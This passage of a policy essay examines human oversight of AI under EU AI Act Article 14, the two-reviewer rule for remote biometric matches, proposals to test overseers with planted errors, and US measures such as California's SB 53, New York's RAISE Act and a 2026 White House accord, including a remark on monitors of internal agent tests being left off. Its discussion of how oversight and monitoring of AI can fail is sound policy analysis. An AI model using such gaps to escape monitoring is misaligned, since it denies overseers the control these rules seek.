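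This makes Article 14's warning about over-reliance seem inadequate. If people accept plausible advice from any source, telling them to distrust computers addresses only part of the problem. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), which tested a draft of the rule against conditions in public services, found that the draft contained little about what overseers are responsible for. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far in claiming that there is no evidence such oversight works. A second technician could have saved Knight Capital. Most of these studies also concern judgements about individual people, where even experts disagree about the right answer, and which are harder than stopping a machine that is plainly malfunctioning.

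When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the Act requires two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border control. If each reviewer misses 30% of false matches and their errors are unrelated, both will miss only 9%. If the same resemblance fools both reviewers, the figure could stay close to 30%.

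Green would require an agency to show that its form of oversight works before it uses an algorithm. Under Article 14, a regulator could ask a provider to test human overseers with planted errors, as developers can test AI supervisors. The rule would then depend on how well people supervise a system, and would keep the system off the market if they could not catch its errors. This would be close to Amodei's idea of blocking models whose safety has not kept up, but it would cover hiring software as well as frontier models.

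### Which diagnosis the US measures follow

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, resembles the EU's rules for powerful models but has no equivalent of Article 14. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold, so the developer in the coding example would have duties under the EU Act but not under SB 53. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. As in the EU, capability determines who has duties, and those duties are mostly supervision and disclosure.

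SB 53 addresses developers' internal use of their models more clearly than the EU law does. In a passage that Pistillo quotes, it expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from such use. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, regulates large developers similarly and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Neither law imposes the cap on training compute that advocates of a halt want.

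The White House accord of September 2026 relies on supervising the companies. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Because it is voluntary, a company could ignore its auditor without breaking any law.

SB 53 is binding, but much of what it requires depends on what a company has written in its own framework, so a company that promises less has fewer obligations. If OpenAI had promised to monitor every internal test of its agents, leaving the monitors off in July could have been a violation.
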